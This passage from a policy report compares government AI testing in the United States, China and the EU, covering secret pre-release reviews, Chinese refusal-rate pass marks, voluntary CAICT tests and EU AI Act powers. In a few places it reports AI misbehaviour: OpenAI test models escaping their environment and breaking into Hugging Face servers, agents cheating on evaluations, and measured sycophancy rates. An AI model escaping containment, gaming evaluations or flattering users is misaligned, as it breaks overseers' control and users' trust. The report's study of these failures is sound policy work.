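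CAISI has still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after news of the instruction broke. The page for the renamed centre features this assessment and an older post about agents that cheat on evaluations, but no report on an American model. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or lifted the pause.

CAISI had already published evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In the later one, it ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro against other models on a combination of nine widely used public benchmarks in subjects such as cybersecurity, coding and mathematics. The government had little control over what the benchmarks tested, but it chose which ones to combine and published the ranking under its own name.

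These reports are mainly useful to buyers. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers. Chinese developers can also read the reports and fix the flaws, though there is no evidence on whether they have.

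These reports would be more useful to buyers if CAISI published equally detailed ones on American models. A company choosing between a cheap Chinese model and an expensive American one can now read the government's criticisms of the Chinese model, but may never learn what the same testers found wrong with the American one.

### Control over access before the benchmark was due

The government intervened twice in model releases in June, before the benchmark's deadline of 1 August. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, says that nobody had used this export authority to control access to an AI model before. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos before the office lifted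 all the controls on 30 June.

Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

These interventions had a bigger immediate effect on AI products than anything NIST has published. They also make it harder to call the framework voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that they showed the order to be a preapproval system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

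Both are right that developers now have reason to fear refusing. If a company has seen the government take a rival's product off the market in an hour and a half, it will probably agree when officials ask for 30 days' access. But this pressure comes from export controls rather than from owning a test. A government could apply it with a poor benchmark or none at all, and no public evidence shows that a score decided either case.

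### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the White House did not intend to "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies.

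Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a near-final model is more realistic, but leaves less time to change it before its planned release.

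*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, although officials told companies they were considering adding them. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has released them. However, a review that delayed American open models could send more users to Chinese ones.

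The secrecy also affects Britain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models even if their developers value its work.

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate White House accord, which did not settle the dispute over the framework. The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'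 Safety Accord*).

On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

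Those messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing customers for early access five weeks before they finished the framework. The messages are the strongest evidence that the government influences who gets a new model, though they don't show that it influences how companies train one.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of 6 November. In December 2026, the public therefore still knows about the framework mainly from leaks and a list of documents that nobody outside the process can read.

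### Reasons for secrecy

A hacking benchmark can be kept secret for good reasons. The questions may describe unfixed weaknesses in real systems, and developers could train on them if they leaked. If the threshold were public, companies would know exactly how capable a model can be before it triggers a review. The scores themselves might help criminals choose a model, although developers already reveal some of this information. Anthropic, for instance, held back the full release of Mythos and let selected organisations use it to look for security flaws.

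The reasons for withholding the framework are weaker. In its October letter, the government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It relied partly on an exemption that applies only to properly classified information, but in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Either officials later classified some or all of it, or the official spoke imprecisely.

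The government's reason for withholding the names of trusted partners is easier to understand. Officials took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had supplied for national security purposes.

Protect Democracy is asking for the procedure, the participants and the criteria for access, so that Congress and the courts can tell what the government is doing and whether it favours anyone. It is not asking for the benchmark or its thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, made a similar point: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has co-sponsored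 a bill to put a civilian agency in charge. She told Nolan that people could see and question the work there.

Secrecy may also undermine the framework's own aims. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry in the industry that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. A small developer might learn only late in training that its model is covered, while a large one could have planned for the extra month from the start.

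### Who can respond to a result

The American programmes let different people see the questions and the results, and this affects how much each can influence.

| Programme | Who sees the questions | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| AITE | NIST and the data provider | Everyone |
| CAISI's tests of American models | CAISI and its partners | The developer and the government, and sometimes the public |
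| CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Everyone, since the benchmarks are public | Everyone |
| Classified cyber benchmark | Officials with clearance | The government, plus developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

A developer can respond to a private test result if the result is detailed enough. CAISI's agreements allow for this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported strengthening their safeguards after government tests. The classified benchmark may be less useful to engineers. Suppose the NSA tells a company that its model is covered, but not whether the model was good at finding software flaws or at moving through a network unnoticed. The company could delay the release or limit access, but it wouldn't know which skill to train out or which requests to block.

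Everyone else can do even less, because both the questions and the scores are secret. A competitor cannot try to beat a score it never sees, a bank cannot choose the model that did best, and outside researchers cannot find mistakes in the test the way FutureHouse did with the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The government therefore gives up the influence that NIST's face recognition tests had through rankings and buyers. NIST published each vendor's error rates in those tests while keeping the photographs secret, so a government can publish results without releasing the test material.

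In July 2026, AI models in an internal test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, published their own analysis of some 1,300 agent transcripts. Any developer could then check its own test environments for the same weaknesses. But as Protect Democracy argues, developers and independent evaluators can't know whether the government's review looks for this kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap they assume it covers.

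## China: voluntary test platforms beside a mandatory safety assessment

China publishes the pass marks for its main AI test in a national standard, whereas the United States keeps classified the test that decides which models its officials review. A company must satisfy China's internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

Research bodies close to the government also run voluntary tests, which people often confuse with this mandatory assessment. The mandatory assessment mainly covers the content of a model's answers. The voluntary tests cover much more, from invented facts to the safety of AI smartphones, but a company can launch without taking them.

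### Filing a chatbot

China issued rules on generative AI in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most AI products open to the public.

Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed this process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public product, it then submits a report on its own safety assessment, its data-labelling rules, the keywords it blocks and the questions it used for testing. It also opens test accounts for the regulator's provincial office so that officials or their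 contractors can question the model before launch. If the testers dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot fail, because it can always adjust the model and resubmit. The government publishes only the successes, so outsiders don't know how many companies are still revising and resubmitting. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had filed. The count included 60 models from academic institutions that may never have meant to put them online, so the 45% is not a pass rate.

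Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about whether the system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' view that many companies now merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan considers the system closer to licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots in 2024. The lawyers also described the procedure as informal and constantly changing, so a company filing today may face a different process.

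Many more companies now go through it. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of which completed their filing that year, or more than one a day. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 more for January and February, and another Digital Policy Alert entry lists 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the regulator was already struggling with the volume in 2024, when the total was under 200, so officials seem unlikely to examine every service closely.

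### The pass marks

The rules for the test are in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
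| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

The first group includes both political content and material that almost any government would want to restrict. None of the 31 entries mentions the ability to hack, help make a weapon or escape human control, the abilities that most concern the British and American institutes.

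The company then needs three question banks. The first is meant to draw out harmful content, the second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers, 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, on both checks |
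| Should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The content bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. These quotas account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It has to update all three banks at least once a month.

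A model that refused every question would produce no harmful content and score 100% on the first two tests. The standard therefore requires the third bank to include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" that the model has to answer. Developers have to teach the model which questions about Chinese politics are acceptable, and cannot block the whole subject.

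Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on the minimum samples. Human checkers find 930 of 1,000 answers clean (93%) and the software finds 915 clean (91.5%), so the model passes the content test. It also passes the test on questions it should refuse, refusing 288 of 300 (96%). But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), and the limit is 5%. The model fails the assessment because the standard requires every result to meet its threshold.

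The company's engineers might now adjust the model to refuse slightly less often. If it refuses four fewer questions in each bank, the third score falls to 14 out of 300, which passes, but the second falls to 284 out of 300, or 94.7%, and the model fails again. To pass both tests, the engineers must make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

Chance also affects the result near the limit. If the third bank has 500 questions and a model refuses 30 of them, its true refusal rate is 6%. About one time in six, a random draw of 300 questions will include 15 or fewer of those 30, and a model that should fail will pass.

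The standard also covers training data. A company must sample a source, such as a website, before collecting data from it, and cannot use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Once the data are ready, assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. An automatic check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

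A catalogue entry classes *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) as a recommended standard, and the appendix with the refusal rates is headed "for reference". But the standard's introduction describes it as support for filing. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Companies that filed had to carry out that document's assessment and submit the report. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, thinks it unclear how far companies will follow the standards while racing to release models. Companies probably take the refusal tests more seriously than the paperwork, because officials can quickly check a chatbot's answers.

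### Companies write their own questions

The Chinese state decides which risks to test, the size of the question banks and the pass marks, but the company writes the questions and marks the answers. A developer can't do either in NIST's AITE. A Chinese company could write 500 questions that are easy for its model, although it has to submit them to the regulator, and officials can test the model with their own questions.

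Nobody has published those official questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to be mainly about content. The uncertainty may help the regulator, because companies that can't train their models on the exact questions have to prepare for anything officials might ask.

The standard openly encourages companies to train for the test. It suggests, among other measures, that they "optimize the model" using a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, then test it again. Its rules for building question banks include no instruction to keep the training questions separate from the test questions. Assessors also look at the company's training records, which they expect to contain test results and evidence of this optimisation.

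Companies in Britain and the United States seldom release evidence of this kind. The Chinese government asks for it but does not publish it, so the public still cannot measure the effect. But a company that did no safety training would struggle to complete the assessment.

Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

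### CAICT's voluntary tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research body, runs the most active voluntary programme. CAICT tests general capability on its Fangsheng platform and safety through its separate AI Safety Benchmark. An industry alliance helps with the safety tests and recruits companies to take part.

The first safety results came out in April 2024, and updates followed every quarter. The first results covered some speculative subjects, including whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *Abandoned?*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. At the end of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against attacks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions), which CAISI also tests for. In early 2025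 it reported only on hallucination, or making things up. In one hallucination evaluation, all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Ding concluded at the time that the programme was shrinking, but later corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed a set of tests on models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 such models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu (now called Z.ai). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

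For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The round includes tests of coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and automated security testing by agents. In April, CAICT opened a separate test for "skills", the packaged tools and instructions that let an AI agent do things in other software. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a national research centre for industrial security, lists three areas for that test, with 15 indicators and more than 70 items in total: reliable execution, controllable scheduling and compliance.

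CAICT has found safety problems in Chinese models. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found that 6% of the reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new kind of content risk. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit it.

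CAICT did not say which model that was, and most of the results that Ding has reviewed are anonymous. This removes most of the pressure that a ranking can create. NIST named even the vendor that came last in its face recognition tests, whereas a Chinese developer can fail CAICT's test without its customers finding out. CAICT may accept this to get companies to take part, and it may help them more in private. Companies that do well can show buyers a certificate.

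On 5 November 2026 CAICT published its latest results, from a test of sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with the user at the expense of the facts or its own judgement. *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, gives the average rate across 26 models as 9.4% and the highest as 25.5%. Eleven models were below 5%, fourteen were above 10%, and only one was in between. Some developers have evidently got this problem largely under control and others have not, but the news summary does not name any of them, so a hospital or school choosing a model cannot use it to tell which are which.

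### The industry ministry, Shanghai and Beijing

The industry ministry is also building a benchmark through another of its research bodies, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, reported in July that work had started and that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. The benchmark will examine content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Some tests will use automated attacks, and people will check the results.

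The plan mentions 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped to draft, so the list is probably the same. If it is, companies that now write their own questions for the compulsory assessment could soon have a shared set owned by the government. The centre says the platform should help industry with compliance. Companies that help build the platform would know much about the questions in advance.

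OpenCompass is more like Britain's Inspect. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institute, develops it as a framework for running hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo compares OpenCompass to shared scientific infrastructure and considers the laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator, partly because it trains large models itself. That also makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies it would evaluate. Triolo sees little public evidence that it can demand early access to their models or that its findings affect regulatory approval.

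The laboratory's safety testing has been less impressive than its software. In 2023 it built Flames, a Chinese-language benchmark of values, with Fudan University. When Ding checked in 2025, nobody had updated the benchmark's code page since December 2023, and the OpenCompass leaderboard still showed the original results.

FlagEval belongs to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed research institute that also develops models. The platform ranks Chinese and foreign models by name, mainly on capability.

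| System | Who sets the questions | Who takes part | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing assessment | The company, then officials in their own checks | Providers of public AI services | The names of services that pass |
| CAICT's safety tests | CAICT, with an industry alliance | Companies that register, and models CAICT selects | Overall results, mostly without names |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | A ministry research centre, with recruited companies | Not yet settled | Nothing so far |
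| OpenCompass | Many benchmark authors, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Anyone who runs the software | Software and named rankings |
| FlagEval | The Beijing Academy and other benchmark authors | Models the Academy selects or developers submit | Named rankings |

### Why China has no single testing institute

China's nominal counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris AI summit in early 2025. It is a network of existing organisations rather than a laboratory with its own testers. Triolo thinks China chose this structure deliberately. China often spreads responsibility for an important technology among overlapping institutions, as it has for semiconductors and biotechnology, and several of the bodies active in AI safety were already testing models or writing standards.

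China may also have had less need for a new tester, because its internet regulator, unlike AISI, had been able to demand test accounts since 2023. The regulator lacked expertise in dangers other than forbidden content, but the network includes people who have some.

In March 2026 a district of Beijing opened a centre that tests the security of data and AI and will also assess risks and develop standards (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). In May, Li (2026) reported in *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality* that China was writing national standards for measuring AI performance and setting up centres for metrology, the science of measurement. They cover 14 sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing and transport. The measurements could matter a lot to a company that sells AI to hospitals if hospitals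 begin to ask for them.

Also in May, the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, announced an initiative to test AI cybersecurity under the guidance of several agencies, including the CAC. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) classifies it as a testing requirement under deliberation, so it may or may not become compulsory. It would cover some areas that the 31 risks do not.

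Chinese officials acknowledge gaps in their testing. In September TC260, the committee behind the national standard, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and could develop beyond human control. At the launch Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC, said that China still did not have experts routinely testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, or testing how strong safeguards are. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China National Radio, reports his remarks and quotes a researcher who describes a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Companies must already look for backdoors under the compulsory assessment, so Wang's remarks suggest that the requirement has not led to much serious testing.

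### What changed in the models

The lawyers' accounts are the most direct evidence that the compulsory assessment changes models. According to the lawyers, companies could not launch their models until officials were satisfied, so they fine-tuned them between rounds of assessment. No British or American test has a comparable record of developers retraining a model to get permission to release it. However, the accounts are secondhand and anonymous, and they do not describe how any particular model's behavior changed.

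Studies of finished models are consistent with this. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models, and the Chinese models refused considerably more often. The assessment does not explain all of this difference, because Chinese developers train partly on text from a censored internet and had reasons to avoid political trouble long before chatbot standards existed.

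A more precise clue comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, which reports that the model scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 68.0% for DeepSeek's earlier V3. The paper attributes the drop mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training, and says it would have scored over 70% without that training. DeepSeek therefore accepted a lower score on a benchmark it publishes in order to make the model more cautious. The paper does not connect the safety training to the filing rules, and any responsible developer would do some. But a company that cares about benchmark scores usually needs a reason to accept a lower one, and the filing rules may have been part of it.

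It is much harder to find a model that changed because of a voluntary test. CAICT's results might have persuaded Alibaba or Z.ai to fix their coding models, but showing this would require named scores for successive versions. Chinese developers also leave these tests out when they advertise. Their main announcements in 2025 featured much the same benchmarks as their American competitors' did:

| Model | Benchmarks featured at release |
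|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | AIME 2024, MATH-500, Codeforces, SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond, MMLU |
| Alibaba's Qwen3, April 2025 | AIME 2024 and 2025, LiveCodeBench, Codeforces, Aider, ArenaHard, LiveBench, BFCL, MultiIF |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.5, July 2025 | AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, TAU-bench, BFCL, BrowseComp |

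These tests measure mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools and how well a model follows instructions. None comes from CAICT.

Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these developers released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had a public safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately. The regulator required them to assess any model they offered to the Chinese public, so it presumably holds many of the unpublished results.

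### The pull of the gate

Graylin's impression from the same Shanghai conference was that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. If he is right, they attend first to the filing assessment, which they need in order to launch, and give CAICT's voluntary tests only the attention that remains.

A pass/fail assessment gives a company no reason to improve once its model is comfortably above every threshold, whereas a company in second place on a public ranking still wants to be first. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions passes, just as one that refuses 99% does. In practice, a developer will want some margin above the threshold, since officials ask their own questions and can return after launch.

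The mandatory assessment also affects only what it measures. It has probably made Chinese models more careful about politics and pornography, but there is no reason to expect that it has made them less useful to hackers. Triolo thinks Chinese attention to hacking and weapons is growing. CAICT's tests cover more of the newer risks, such as those from agents and code, than the filing standard does, but they are voluntary, so companies can ignore them more easily.

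Some companies can also avoid the mandatory assessment. Products used only by businesses face less strict requirements, and Bit Wise suggests that companies may focus on those, or launch abroad while they wait for a decision at home. Foreign users may still get a model shaped by Chinese rules. R1's refusals came from its training, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website, so anyone who downloaded the model got them too.

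## European Union: legal powers supported by contracted tests

Like China's internet regulator, the European Commission can order a company to give the regulator's testers access to an AI model. But developers can release a model in Europe before any official has examined it, and they largely choose their own tests. The Commission has therefore hired contractors to build tests that developers will not see, so its staff can check what companies tell them.

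### The duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns products, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could harm public health, security or fundamental rights across the EU. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

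The Act requires providers, the companies that put such a model on the market, to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The quotation is from *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part of the law. Providers must also attack the model to look for weaknesses, and document the results. The article doesn't specify a protocol or tool, so a provider could use Inspect, its own software or a contractor's.

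The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that month, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Companies that sign test their own models and also bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They send any reports from these evaluators to the Commission's AI Office along with their Model Report, which describes how they assessed and reduced the model's risks. The Office can therefore get results from someone other than the developer without running tests or using its legal powers.

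The developer still chooses the evaluator, and can go without one if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Much therefore depends on who counts as qualified, and the AI Office was still working that out in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experienced evaluators to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and expert these organisations should be. The action plan, dated 7 July, promised formal criteria.

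The criteria for evaluators could affect testing more than any single benchmark would. If they required a secure facility for holding a model's weights, for example, only a few organisations would qualify, and their methods would become the European norm. If the criteria were loose, a developer could pick an evaluator it expected to be lenient. The Commission notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so strict criteria would probably send much of the work abroad at first.

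### A year between duties and enforcement

| Date | What began or begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties for general-purpose models, including evaluation of those with systemic risk |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to evaluate these models and fine their providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers' duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

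The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms when the duties began, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives the start date of the Commission's power to evaluate. In the year between those dates, a provider that neglected its tests was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it.

The amendments came into force six days before the Commission's powers did, and they did not change its power to evaluate. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which shows the law as of 27 July, marks no changes to that article. The amendments did widen the AI Office's responsibilities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. For instance, it would supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, but not usually one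 that a bank builds on the same model.

The main delay was for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the postponement of the obligations for these systems among the main changes. Legislators had relied on engineers to fill in the details of the law through technical standards. The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of these standards and of the bodies meant to assess the systems, which had made compliance harder than expected.

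### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested don't settle whether the provider is obeying the Act. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it may discuss the provider's internal tests and safeguards before starting the evaluation. The Act does not require an evaluation of every new model.

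Once the Office decides to evaluate a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Office to request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, which could decide whether a test is feasible. Suppose a test has 100 agent tasks, each takes two hours, and the evaluators run each one five times. The runs total 1,000 hours. If the provider allows only one run at a time, the test takes about 42 days, but with 25 runs at once it takes 40 hours.

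Another provision lets the Commission protect secret questions by making the provider switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Otherwise the provider could read the questions on its own servers and train its next model on them. The Commission could avoid relying on the provider by running the weights on its own computers, but it would need enough computing power. AISI and CAISI, which also test closed models, have to negotiate access.

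The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. A ban would be simpler, but it might exclude many of the people who have recently tested the best models. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who is clearly not independent. These rules are separate from the criteria for evaluators whom developers hire under the Code.

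If a provider breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, require it to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring approval before a general-purpose model is released, but providers can release a model unless the Commission finds grounds to block it.

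A fine involves a longer procedure. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see much of the Commission's file. The Commission can withhold confidential information and its own internal documents, but it may also disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. If its best evidence came from a secret test, the Commission might therefore have to choose between defending the result and keeping all the questions secret.

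The power to evaluate has applied for only four months. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce when it begins an evaluation, so the public might not hear about the first one until much later.

### Six contracts for €9 million

To use these powers, the AI Office needs tests and people who can run them. In 2025 it issued a tender worth €9,080,000 (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, and bids were due by 25 August (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025).

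| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets similar tasks for the first five lots. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could happen and how capable a model would have to be to cause it. They then build new tests that are "private to the Commission", add existing public ones, and write a standard procedure and a report template. They brief the Office regularly and carry out more complex studies when it asks.

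For the first lot, workshop participants might consider someone with little training who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The contractors could divide the project into steps and find that most amateurs fail when an experiment goes wrong and they can't tell why. They would then write questions about failed experiments, have virologists answer them for comparison, and set a threshold. If the virologists averaged 40% and a new model scored 60%, the Office would have reason to examine the model's safeguards more closely, but it still wouldn't know whether amateurs could act on the model's advice.

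An uplift study tests that more directly. It gives similar tasks to people with and without the model and compares how well they do. Suppose 12 of 30 volunteers with the model succeed at a harmless laboratory task, against 6 of 30 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.115,

or 11.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the model may have doubled the success rate or made no difference. With 120 people in each group and the same rates of success, the interval would narrow to roughly 9 to 31 points. But the study would then need 240 volunteers, and the contractors might have to repeat it for a better model six months later.

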